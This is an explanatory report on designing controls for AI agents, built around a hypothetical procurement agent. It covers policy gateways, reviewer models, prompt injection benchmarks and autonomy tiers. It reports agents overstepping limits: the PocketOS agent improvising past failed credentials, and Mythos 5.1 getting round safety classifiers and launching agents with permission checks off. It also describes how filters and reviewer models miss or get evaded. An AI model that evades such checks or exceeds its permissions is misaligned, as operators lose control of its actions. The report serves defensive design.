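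Approval has to be repeatable because tools change. OpenAI notes that an update may let a read-only connection change data. It recommends that every tool have an owner and a record of its expected effects, and that new functions stay blocked until the owner reviews them. Reviewers should also look at combinations of tools. A tool that reads contracts and a tool that sends email may each be acceptable, but together they can send a contract to a competitor. For outside services, OpenAI suggests asking the supplier for its threat model and past security audits. A small supplier may have neither, in which case the company can look for another product or keep the tool away from anything sensitive.

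A system also needs a safe way to fail. The agencies advise that an agent in an uncertain situation should stop and pass the case to a person. PocketOS's agent improvised instead when its credentials failed. CoSAI suggests basing the response on risk, since some systems should halt while others can fall back on a few predictable functions. For example, if the vendor database went down, the procurement agent could keep sorting invoices but should not pay any.

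Reversibility covers both the agent and its actions. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent, so that operators can return to one that behaved well. Undoing an action can be harder. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, provided the agent could not reach the backup too, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. It can hold a payment for a while before releasing it, so that there is time to cancel, much as Railway now holds deletions. The company cannot recall leaked information, so it has to prevent leaks.

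Finally, the agent must not be able to alter its own logs. The agencies describe a malicious insider who asks a software update agent with broad write access to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. Two of the agencies' recommendations would have protected the logs: running agents in environments that cannot write to them, and holding every request to delete a log until a person approves it. CoSAI wants the logs to cover inputs, plans, tool use, communications and outputs. In the fraudulent invoice case, investigators could then read the supplier's email as the model received it. But complete logs are large and full of personal and commercial information, and OpenAI advises keeping only the content that reviewers need.

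### Requirements for the procurement agent

The company could end up with the eight requirements below. The figures and job titles are invented, and a real company would enter a person's name under "Owner".

| Threat | Requirement | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email persuades the agent to use a fraudster's account (ASI01) | The payment system refuses payments to any bank account that an employee has not confirmed by calling the number on file | Request one dollar for an unconfirmed account. The system must refuse | Head of accounts payable |
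| The agent makes a commitment outside its task (ASI02) | The payment system refuses any payment that an approved purchase order does not cover | Request a payment without an order, and one that exceeds the amount left on an order. Both must fail | Head of purchasing |
| The agent splits an invoice to avoid approval (ASI02) | Approval is necessary once the agent's payments on one order exceed 5,000 dollars in total | Request two payments of 4,000 dollars on the same order. The second must wait | Financial controller |
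| An attacker takes over the agent's account or machine (ASI03) | The agent can reach only its mailbox, purchase orders, vendor records and the payment system | From the agent's machine and account, try to open contracts, payroll and an outside website. Every attempt must fail | Head of IT |
| A tool or an update contains malicious code (ASI04) | The agent can use only approved tools in approved versions | Install an unlisted tool and an unreviewed update on a test copy. The agent must be unable to run either | Supplier security manager |
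| The agent improvises when a system fails | No payment goes out while the vendor database is unavailable | Disconnect the database on a test copy and submit 20 invoices. No payment may go out | Lead engineer |
| A wrong payment goes unnoticed at first (ASI08) | Every payment waits 24 hours, and finance staff can cancel it during that time | Cancel a waiting payment, then try to release another early from the agent's account. No money may move | Treasurer |
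| Someone uses the agent to hide evidence | The agent's account cannot change or delete logs | Try to edit one log entry and delete another. Both attempts must fail | Head of security operations |

The first requirement would now apply to the invoice with the new bank account. The agent might still treat the email as genuine, change the vendor record and request the payment of 3,200 dollars, but the payment system would block it until an employee had called the supplier. Changes to bank details should be rare compared with payments, so the calls would take little time.

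Most of the tests send a request directly to another system and do not involve the model. They take minutes and should give the same result each time, so the company can repeat them after every change to the agent or its tools.

Some risks remain. An employee might confirm an account carelessly, and a supplier might bill for goods it never delivered. None of the eight requirements would stop the agent from emailing one supplier's prices to another, because the agent needs both the vendor records and the ability to write to suppliers. The company could limit replies to a few fixed templates, but that would make the agent less useful for resolving queries.

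### How Google and Meta differ

Large developers have published their own designs. Google's, described by Díaz and colleagues, has principles much like CoSAI's: agents need identifiable human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. It combines two layers of defence. In the first, conventional software outside the model checks each action against fixed rules before it happens. It might block purchases above 500 dollars and ask the user to confirm those between 100 and 500. It can also take earlier steps into account, such as whether the agent has just read something from a suspicious source. The second layer uses AI. Developers train the model on examples of attacks, and separate models look for signs of manipulation or estimate whether a plan will cause harm.

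Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the combination of an agent's abilities. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

In Meta's examples, a research assistant may browse the web freely if it runs in a sandbox without private data, and an internal coding agent may change live systems if it reads only material from trusted authors. An agent that needs all three must have human approval or another reliable check.

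The procurement agent has all three, since it reads email from strangers, works in the company's financial systems and sends money. Meta's rule would therefore prohibit it from running unsupervised, whatever the size of the payment. Google's design has no such prohibition, so whether the agent could run unsupervised would depend on the rules the company wrote for each action. Those rules might bring the agent close to what Meta allows. Meta accepts an email assistant that can write only to trusted recipients, and paying only confirmed accounts is a similar restriction. But the procurement agent also edits vendor records and writes to suppliers, so the company would have to restrict those actions as well.

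Meta's rule is easier to apply early because a designer can check it on paper before anyone builds the agent. It is also narrower, since Meta says it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The unwanted subscription renewal, for example, could happen without an attacker. Google's design also covers mistakes, such as sending a project update to the wrong Mike, but it requires someone to write rules for a huge range of actions. Díaz and colleagues admit that this is hard to scale and that a fixed rule often lacks context. For example, sending an email after reading a document might be what the user wanted, or it might be a leak.

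The companies also rely on AI-based defences to different degrees. Google uses them as one of its two layers, although Díaz and colleagues consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions. Meta currently prefers conventional software and human approval, and treats supervision by other AI agents as a research project. OpenAI's position is close to both. It would let a model flag doubtful cases, but would never rely on it as the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

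None of the three publishes figures on how well its design works. Díaz and Olive (2025), summarising the Google paper, call the framework "aspirational", so it is best read as a statement of Google's aims.

### Are agents too unpredictable to secure in advance?

One might object that designers cannot secure a system whose behaviour they cannot predict, and much of the support for this objection comes from the agencies themselves. They write that agents may combine tools in unexpected ways and behave differently during evaluation. They also consider current evaluation methods so limited that reliably validating an agent's security is "nearly impossible".

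The usual reply is that design can limit the damage an agent does without predicting its behaviour. CoSAI argues that strict limits matter because nobody can foresee the path an agent will take. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for LLM applications, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and controlling what it can access, decide and do. Google has built an open-source example, a customer support agent that handles returns. According to Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, the agent's design assumes that someone could manipulate it, and safeguards outside the model check its actions.

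The reply is convincing for payments. If the requirements in the table hold, the procurement agent can pay only confirmed accounts, and no more than the amounts left on approved orders. The company can then calculate its largest possible loss from these payments without knowing anything about the model.

The reply is weaker where harmful and legitimate actions look the same from outside, as with the email that reveals another supplier's prices. It also assumes the designers have found every route to the harm. At PocketOS they had missed one, which the agent found. Limits can also have bugs, as Cursor's Plan Mode did, and a more capable agent may be better at finding them. This is why the agencies want operators to keep testing whether an agent can evade its safeguards.

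Tighter limits can reduce these risks, but they also make the agent less useful. OpenAI warns that too much friction may push employees toward unsupervised tools. If the worst remaining outcome is unacceptable, the company should give the agent a smaller job. The procurement agent could prepare payments for an employee to release, or conventional software could pay the routine invoices.

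## How are limits enforced while an agent works?

A requirement such as "no payments to unconfirmed accounts" needs software that checks each payment before the money moves. The usual design is a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that receives every request the model generates. The gateway passes each request to a policy decision point, the service that decides whether to allow it, and then enforces the decision. InfoQ (2026) describes a gateway in Microsoft's Foundry platform that handles authentication, usage quotas and policy enforcement. Microsoft (2026) presents an open-source toolkit that checks agents' actions against fixed rules.

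### One payment request, step by step

Suppose the procurement agent has read an invoice for 4,900 dollars from the furniture supplier and is ready to pay it.

1. The model generates a request to use the payment tool, with the amount, the order number and the bank account.
2. The request goes to the gateway. Only the gateway has a key to the payment system, so the agent cannot pay anyone directly. The gateway checks that the request really comes from the procurement agent.
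3. The gateway puts the request into a standard form. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, use four fields, following Cedar, a language for writing access rules. Here the principal is the procurement agent, the action is "pay", and the resource is the supplier's bank account. The context is everything else, such as the amount, the time and what the company has already paid this supplier today.
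4. The policy decision point compares the request with the company's rules and returns a decision. In the design by Raghav and colleagues, it can also return obligations, which are extra steps such as notifying someone or asking an employee for approval.
5. The gateway allows, changes or refuses the payment and reports the result to the agent. A change might be a 24-hour hold on the money.
6. The gateway writes a log entry with the request, the facts behind the decision, the version of the rules and the result.

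The facts in the context should come from the company's own systems. If the agent reports whether an employee has confirmed the account, anyone who deceives the agent also gets past the rule.

A company also has to decide what happens after a refusal. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) suggest that a block should end the task and alert someone, but they also allow a milder response that pauses the task for approval or gives the agent a hint. Claude Code, by contrast, allows retries. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model learns why the check refused an action and may look for a safer route, until it has had three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Retries save legitimate work, but they also give a manipulated agent more chances to get past the check, so stopping at the first refusal seems safer for payments.

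If the policy decision point fails, the gateway must either refuse everything or let everything through. Where regulation demands control, Kaptein and colleagues accept only refusal as the default. With that default, some of the procurement agent's payments would be late.

### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues also describe such rules mathematically. They start from the execution path, the ordered sequence of steps an agent has taken in a task, which they write as P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). Each step has a type, an input and an output. The type is a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent. A policy is then a function:

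π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- P is the path so far.
- s\* is the action the agent proposes to take next. Its type and input are known, but it has no output yet.
- Σ is a shared record of facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have opened which kinds of data.

The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. An agent may still take different paths on different days, but an auditor with the log can recompute every decision.

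One of the sample policies returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action, such as sending an email outside the company, and its path contains no human approval. Another applies when an agent tries to send something outside, and returns the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data the agent has touched, divided by the highest possible level. A third returns 1 if an agent that has seen one side of an information barrier, such as the separation between a bank's advisers and its traders, tries to act on the other side.

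An access list is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 otherwise, ignoring the path, the details of the action and the shared record. It can therefore block all of an agent's emails, but it can't single out those sent after the agent has viewed confidential data.

A prompt instruction does not fit the definition because nothing evaluates the proposed action and returns a result. The instruction only changes what the model is likely to propose, and if the model proposes the forbidden action anyway, the action goes ahead. The same reasoning applies to an agent that is supposed to consult the policy decision point but can skip the call. The paper's abstract calls prompts a special case too, but its definitions rule this out.

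When several policies apply, the framework combines their results into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If one policy returns 0.2 and another 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This is the probability of at least one violation only if the policies' violations are independent, which is rare for related rules. Kaptein and colleagues also point out that many small scores add up. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, which might block an action even though each policy gave it a low score. Most useful rules avoid this problem because they return only 0 or 1, and any action that breaks one is refused.

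The organisation's objective is to get as much useful work as possible from all its agents while keeping expected violations within a risk budget, B:

maximise E[total utility of tasks] subject to E[sum of final violation scores] ≤ B

E means expected value, and a task's final score is its score at the last step. With B = 0.1, the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks completing at any moment. Including utility matters because an organisation could otherwise reach zero violations by blocking everything.

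Using only the last step can miss earlier violations. Suppose an agent sends out confidential data, then saves a routine note as its last step. The sample policy on data leaks returns 0 for the note because it isn't sent anywhere, so the leak may not count toward the budget. Policies would have to carry earlier violations forward, and several of the samples do not.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has the data to turn the scores into real probabilities. A score of 0.7 should mean that 70 percent of such actions are violations, and checking this would require many recorded paths with each violation marked. Kaptein and colleagues call this the central open problem and report no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops a policy engine of this kind and treats the scores in its product as severity ratings. The framework is useful for working out what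 information a rule needs, but a risk officer could not yet rely on B as a measured quantity.

### Three payments of 4,900 dollars

Suppose a fraudster gets a false invoice for 14,700 dollars into the system, and the agent pays it in three parts, each below the 5,000-dollar limit. To catch such splitting, the company adds a rule that caps payments to one supplier at 10,000 dollars a day. Written as a function, the rule returns 1 if today's total for the supplier plus the new payment exceeds 10,000 dollars, and 0 otherwise.

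| Payment | Amount | Limit of 5,000 per payment | Supplier's total for the day | Cap of 10,000 per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,900 | Allowed | 4,900 | Allowed |
| 2 | 4,900 | Allowed | 9,800 | Allowed |
| 3 | 4,900 | Allowed | 14,700 | Refused |

Each invoice or part-payment may be a separate task with its own path, so the total has to be in the shared record. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give a similar example of five 4,800-dollar transfers to one destination. They point out that engines such as Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which uses Cedar rules, evaluate each request without reference to earlier ones. Such an engine can still enforce the cap if the gateway supplies the day's total in the context, but it will miss patterns that nobody thought to count.

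Simultaneous requests can also exceed the cap. Suppose the company has paid the first 4,900 dollars and the other two requests arrive at the same moment. If both checks read the total before the system records either payment, each calculates a new total of 9,800 dollars and allows the payment. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's engine may miss violations when many agents work at once, because its shared record updates with a delay. The payment system can avoid this problem by reserving the amount of each request before it answers the next one.

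Even with a perfectly enforced cap, the fraudster could take 9,800 dollars a day, or 196,000 dollars over 20 working days, so the company would want a monthly cap too. It should also count payments by bank account, in case two supplier records share one. The cap will sometimes block payments to honest suppliers, for example when three deliveries arrive on the same day. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked, then turning on enforcement after checking the results.

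### What each kind of guardrail can catch

The cap works because its terms are exact. Many other limits, such as "do not reveal one supplier's prices to another", are harder to put into numbers, so companies also use AI to check the agent. A classifier filter is a model trained to separate normal text from likely attacks, and it usually screens what the agent reads. A reviewer model judges whether the user would want the action the agent is about to take.

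| Guardrail | What it can catch | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Mistakes the model can recognise, including ones that no fixed rule describes | A few minutes to write | The model misreads it or follows other text instead |
| Classifier filter | Text that resembles known attacks | A quick check of each input, and lost work when it flags harmless text | Attackers change the wording, or use a false claim that contains no instruction |
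| Reviewer model | Actions that go beyond the user's request | Extra model calls, some delay and some false refusals | It reads too much into a vague request, or lacks the fact that would reveal the problem |
| Hard control | Any action that breaks a precise rule | Engineering work, upkeep and refusals of legitimate exceptions | The rule has a gap, uses a wrong fact, or covers only some of the routes to the harm |

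### Tests of instructions and filters

Many tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in areas such as email, banking and travel booking. The most important figures for each defence are the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes.

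*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated AgentDojo's published results for 76 tasks with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Marking outside text so that the model could recognise it barely helped, and 40.2 percent of attacks still succeeded. Repeating the user's request reduced this to 25.4 percent and raised the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 67.1 to 82.9 percent. A classifier filter cut the attack success rate to 7.9 percent, but the agent completed only 42.1 percent of its ordinary tasks.

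Newer models resist these attacks much better, but filters can still keep agents from completing ordinary tasks, and attackers can partly get around them. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the defence, reports that fewer than 10 percent of fixed attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro without any defence. A filter called PIGuard stopped all of them, but with it the agent completed only 54.4 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5 percent. When the attacks adapted to the filter, 8.2 percent succeeded overall and 13.2 percent in banking.

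Some filters let an agent complete far more of its tasks than others. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared defences against newly generated attacks, 17.5 percent of which succeeded without a defence. A small classifier and a filter based on a larger language model both reduced this to 7.5 percent, but the agent completed only 40 percent of its tasks with the classifier, compared with 90 percent with the larger model. Two other defences, including a model trained to resist injection, did not help. The rates move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only about 40 attacks, so small differences mean little. None of the older, fixed attacks succeeded, with or without a defence, so a company that tested only with those could not have used the results to choose a filter.

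Another approach is to check what caused an action. AttriGuard blocks a tool call if it follows from something the agent has read rather than from the user's request. In tests on AgentDojo, *AttriGuard* (2026) found that more than 75 percent of attacks succeeded against some undefended models in two of the task areas. With the check in place, almost no attacks of the four fixed types succeeded, and agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The approach may suit a procurement agent less well, because nearly everything it does follows from an email it has read.

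### Tests of reviewer models

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a reviewer model in everyday use. Claude Code's "auto mode" skips the review for harmless actions, such as reading a file, and for edits inside the project folder. For everything else, a reviewer model runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking. If that check flags the action, the model reviews it again, reasoning step by step. This saves computation because most actions need only the quick check.

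The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they might contain planted text. The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell where a detail came from. It would see the procurement agent's payment to a bank account but not that the account number came from an email, which is the most important fact in the fraudulent invoice case.

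Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions:

- Of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent.
- Of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17 percent.
- Of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it missed 5.7 percent.

A procurement agent that makes 1,000 payments a month might need 4,000 tool calls, so a false refusal rate of 0.4 percent would mean about 16 mistaken refusals. The 17 percent figure is less certain because, with a sample of 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed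 to overwrite the project's history.

The results depend heavily on how obvious the danger is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which the reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (89 percent), far more than human testers did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work. The reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic improved it in response. The reviewer also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

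BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test that gave a much worse result. The test used 128 scenarios, many deliberately vague, involving jobs such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, and produced 253 actions. The system missed 81.0 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 19.8 percent of the safe ones. Going by the figures, 51 of the 115 misses never reached the reviewer because the rules for routine actions let them through. Another Claude model labelled which actions were dangerous, with some human checking, so the labels may contain errors. But vague requests such as "sort out the overdue invoices" are common in offices, and they leave many decisions to the agent.

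Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes changes. Auto mode has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, which the reviewer should never approve. A model still has to recognise that an action belongs to this category, so hard denies are not hard controls in the sense used here.

### Tests of hard controls

Published tests of hard controls are fewer, and the results depend on how well the rules fit the agent's work. The recalculated AgentDojo results include a tool filter. Before the agent starts, a model reads the task and picks the necessary tools, and software then restricts the agent to those tools. With the filter, 6.5 percent of attacks succeeded, slightly fewer than with the classifier, and the agent completed 69.7 percent of ordinary tasks, about the same as without a defence. The attacks that succeeded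 presumably used tools that the task needed. The same study estimates that limits on the details of each call and on the order of calls would stop a few more attacks, but it did not test these limits on a live agent.

CaMeL is a stricter design that separates instructions from data and tracks how information moves between steps. In the comparison of defences on newly generated attacks, it had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5 percent, which may represent a single successful attack. But the agent completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks. Such a design would be of little use to a company that couldn't adapt the rules to its own work.

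Tailored rules did much better in *LivePI* (2026), a test of OpenClaw agents with access to email, private data, firewall settings and cryptocurrency wallets. No attack succeeded when custom rules were combined with a review of doubtful tool calls. To check the effect on normal work, the researchers also ran 123 ordinary tasks, in which the agents made 899 tool calls. The system sent eight of these for review and blocked one. These results are encouraging, but the same team wrote the rules and the attacks, and the figures measure how often the system interfered rather than how many tasks the agent completed.

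The difference between CaMeL and the *LivePI* rules suggests that hard controls work best for agents with a narrow job, such as the procurement agent.

### What current models achieve on their own

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. The recent figures are far better than those for GPT-4o. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports a further improvement in Anthropic's September 2026 models.

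According to OpenAI figures reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), GPT-6 Sol is 99.99 percent robust to direct attacks and 97.13 percent robust to indirect ones. Indirect attacks come from material the agent reads, such as a supplier's email, so the lower figure is the relevant one here. It implies that about 29 in 1,000 attempts succeed. If an attacker tried repeatedly and each attempt had the same independent chance, 24 emails would give roughly even odds of at least one success. This is only an illustration, because the test attacks may be harder or easier than real ones.

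Anthropic also commissioned a comparison of models with and without a reviewer. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks optimised against an older Claude model. The attackers' goals included financial fraud and data theft.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, without auto mode | 0.09 percent on average |
| The same models, with auto mode | None |
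| GPT-5.6 Sol, with full access | 19.03 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's automatic review | 5.83 percent |

The reviewer made little difference for the Claude models in this test, but it stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. A company should be careful about choosing a supplier on this basis, because Anthropic paid for the test, the setup left out both companies' own browser safeguards, and OpenAI has since updated its review system. Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the attempts covered only 72 different scenarios. Even if attacks could succeed in 4 percent of all such scenarios, a random sample of 72 would include none of the vulnerable ones about one time in 20.

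High scores partly reflect tests that have become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained an AI system to look for new attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but a single successful attack is enough to show that a model is not immune. Better models reduce how often a company has to rely on its hard controls, but they don't justify removing those controls from an agent that makes payments.

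### Rules that depend on meaning

No one has found a reliable way to enforce rules whose terms need interpretation, such as a ban on revealing one supplier's prices to another. A reviewer model can check for violations, but Anthropic's figures show that it will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic tried to reduce the mistakes about consent by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried made the results worse overall.

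Part of the risk comes from open-ended requests. In the banking tasks of *AutoDojo*, with an older Gemini model and no defence, 66.7 percent of attacks succeeded when the user left the choice of action to the agent, compared with 23.2 percent for tasks in between and 13.9 percent when the user specified everything. An exact request makes a planted instruction easier to recognise as foreign. A company could therefore replace "deal with this supplier's email" with "match this invoice to its order and request payment", but it would lose some of the flexibility it bought the agent for.

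Kaptein and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of check by making a reviewer model's opinion one step in the path and using a fixed rule to require that step before certain actions. A rule such as "no email to a supplier without a review for confidential prices" is then deterministic, and the log shows whether the review took place, although the reviewer model's opinion can still be wrong.

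### Harm spread across several agents

Suppose the company adds another agent that registers new suppliers. Each agent stays within its permissions, but together they can create a supplier and pay it, which many companies would not let a single employee do. To prevent this, the payment rule has to depend on who created the supplier record and whether an employee checked it. The shared record can hold this information if both agents go through the same gateway.

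Limits are harder to enforce when one agent delegates part of its task to another. The second agent produces its own path, and it is unclear how much of it the first agent's rules should take into account. Kaptein and colleagues propose at least passing back the highest sensitivity of the data and any information barriers involved. Anthropic found a related problem with its reviewer. An instruction from the first agent looks to the second like a request from the user, so an unauthorised task seems authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task before handing it over and reviews the second agent's actions when it reports back. If this later review finds a problem, Claude Code only adds a warning to the results.

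None of this works well across company boundaries. A supplier's agent may negotiate with the procurement agent, but neither company can see the other's records. A company that rents an agent from a vendor may receive only the agent's logs, in which case it can detect a violation but not prevent it.

### Rules that conflict

A large set of rules will eventually contain contradictions. One rule might allow the agent to pay approved invoices, and another might forbid payments to suppliers under investigation. XACML, an older rule language that Raghav and colleagues build on, handles this in the standard way by letting a company choose how to combine conflicting decisions. The cautious choice is to block an action if any rule forbids it. Marín and Chaudhary similarly propose a series of checks in which each stage can tighten an earlier decision but never relax it.

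Giving priority to the rule that refuses an action is less helpful when both rules require something. A contract may require payment by Friday, while a fraud rule requires holding the money until an employee has reached the supplier by phone. Holding the payment avoids a possible fraud but may break the contract. One rule may also require complete logs while another requires removing personal data from them. Software can detect some of these conflicts, but it can't decide which obligation is more important to the company.

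### Agents that work around the checks

Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not plan around the rules. They consider this reasonable for current agents but fragile, since an agent with a long memory could learn to take steps that each score low but together achieve something forbidden. There is already some evidence against the assumption. The review of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task. In less than 0.01 percent of cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off.

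An agent can do this only if it can access the switch. For the procurement agent, the gateway would run on a separate machine and hold the only key to the payment system, so any new agent that the procurement agent started would face the same rules. The company should also stop the procurement agent from writing and running its own programs, because the job does not require it and a policy engine may treat such a program as a single step without checking the actions inside it.

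## How much may an agent do without a person's approval?

Software can hold a payment until an employee approves it, but someone first has to decide which payments to hold. The usual method is to sort an agent's actions into autonomy tiers, each with a fixed level of independence and human review. Approval protects the company only if the employee checks the action before approving it, and data from 2026 suggest that people who face many requests often don't.

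### Sorting actions into tiers

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by how much harm a wrong action could do, how likely the agent is to make a mistake or be deceived, and whether the organisation could undo the result.

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation, uses similar criteria for an agent that handles internal IT requests. According to *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, Dayos assesses how severe an action's impact would be, whether the impact is reversible and whether a person could feasibly oversee the action. The agent resets passwords on its own, and the company audits these resets every two weeks. For moderately severe problems, the agent proposes a fix and waits for approval. It is not allowed to change anyone's permissions.

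Password resets show that sorting actions by reversibility requires judgment. Dayos treats these resets as fully reversible, and it can reset a password again. But fraudsters sometimes pose as employees to get a new password, and the company can't undo what they read before the password is changed again.

The procurement agent's actions could go into four tiers:

| Tier | What the agent may do | Human review | Actions of the procurement agent |
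|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free | Act alone | Monthly audit of the logs | Read supplier email, search purchase orders, match invoices to orders |
| 2. Cancellable | Act alone, with a delay before the action takes effect | Weekly sample, and a chance to cancel | Make routine payments of up to 5,000 dollars to confirmed accounts (about 920 a month) |
| 3. Approval first | Prepare the action and wait | An employee checks each one | Make the 80 riskiest payments each month, change a supplier's bank details |
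| 4. Prohibited | Nothing | A person does the work | Sign contracts, confirm bank accounts, change its own permissions, delete logs |

Changing bank details costs nothing in itself, but it belongs in tier 3 because it determines where later payments go. Reading email is in tier 1, even though prompt injection usually arrives by email, because a planted instruction does harm only if the agent can act on it.

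The same kind of action can fall into different tiers. A 3,200-dollar payment to an account the company has used for two years is routine, but the same payment to an account that an employee confirmed last week deserves further review. The gateway therefore has to check how long the company has used the account as well as the amount.

The agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise an email that deceives the agent about an invoice could also convince it that nobody needs to check. In a large company, a governance committee would normally set the tiers.

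### Why the agencies and CoSAI disagree

The agencies would limit agents to low-risk tasks and want a person to approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They suggest that actions with moderate stakes should need the agreement of several agents, and that high-stakes actions should also need a person's approval.

Their main reason is that a single unexpected decision can cause damage that is hard to reverse. Agents may also work faster than people can monitor them. An approval requirement stops the agent at the point where a mistake would cause serious damage, even if nobody predicted the mistake.

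CoSAI warns that frequent approvals turn into "security theater" and notes that people are fallible too. It recommends that people set the boundaries in advance and step in only for high-risk or unusual events. The controls could range from simple logging to approval by several people, depending on the task.

The two positions are fairly close on approval, since the agencies do not ask for it on every action and CoSAI accepts human review when the risk is high. They differ more on whether an agent should do high-stakes work at all. CoSAI lists financial transactions among the tasks that need stricter governance, which implies that agents may carry them out. Under the agencies' advice, the procurement agent would probably only prepare payments for an employee to release.

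### What review costs

Suppose an employee needs three minutes to compare a payment with the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's history. Reviewing all 1,000 payments takes 50 hours a month, or two and a half hours every working day. Reviewing only the riskiest 80 takes 4 hours a month, or about 12 minutes a day.

Whether a check is worth three minutes depends on the payment. At an assumed wage of 40 dollars an hour, each check costs 2 dollars. The company can compare this with the expected loss, which is the amount, times the chance that the payment is wrong, times the share of the money it could not recover. The following figures are invented:

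- For a routine payment of 3,000 dollars with a 0.2 percent chance of being wrong and half the money recoverable, the expected loss is 3 dollars. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong payments saves 1.50 dollars on average, less than the check costs.
- For a payment of 3,000 dollars to a recently changed account, with a 5 percent chance of being wrong and only a tenth of the money recoverable, the expected loss is 135 dollars. The same reviewer saves 67.50 dollars.

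The calculation favours selective review, but the company can only estimate the probabilities involved. The calculation is also unsuitable for rare disasters. Nobody can put a sensible probability on an agent giving itself new permissions, so it is simpler to prohibit it.

### How carefully people check

The largest published figures on approval come from Anthropic's data on Claude Code, whose users approve 97 percent of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Many users also avoid the requests altogether. By June 2026, 48 percent of active users of the command-line version had created rules that allowed the agent to run practically any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

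Anthropic then tested whether people notice a clearly dangerous command. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was for. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

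The reviewer model blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent) and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to 943.

These results favour a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own code. A finance employee who is responsible for a payment might do much better. But the commands were obviously dangerous, while a fraudulent invoice is designed to look normal.

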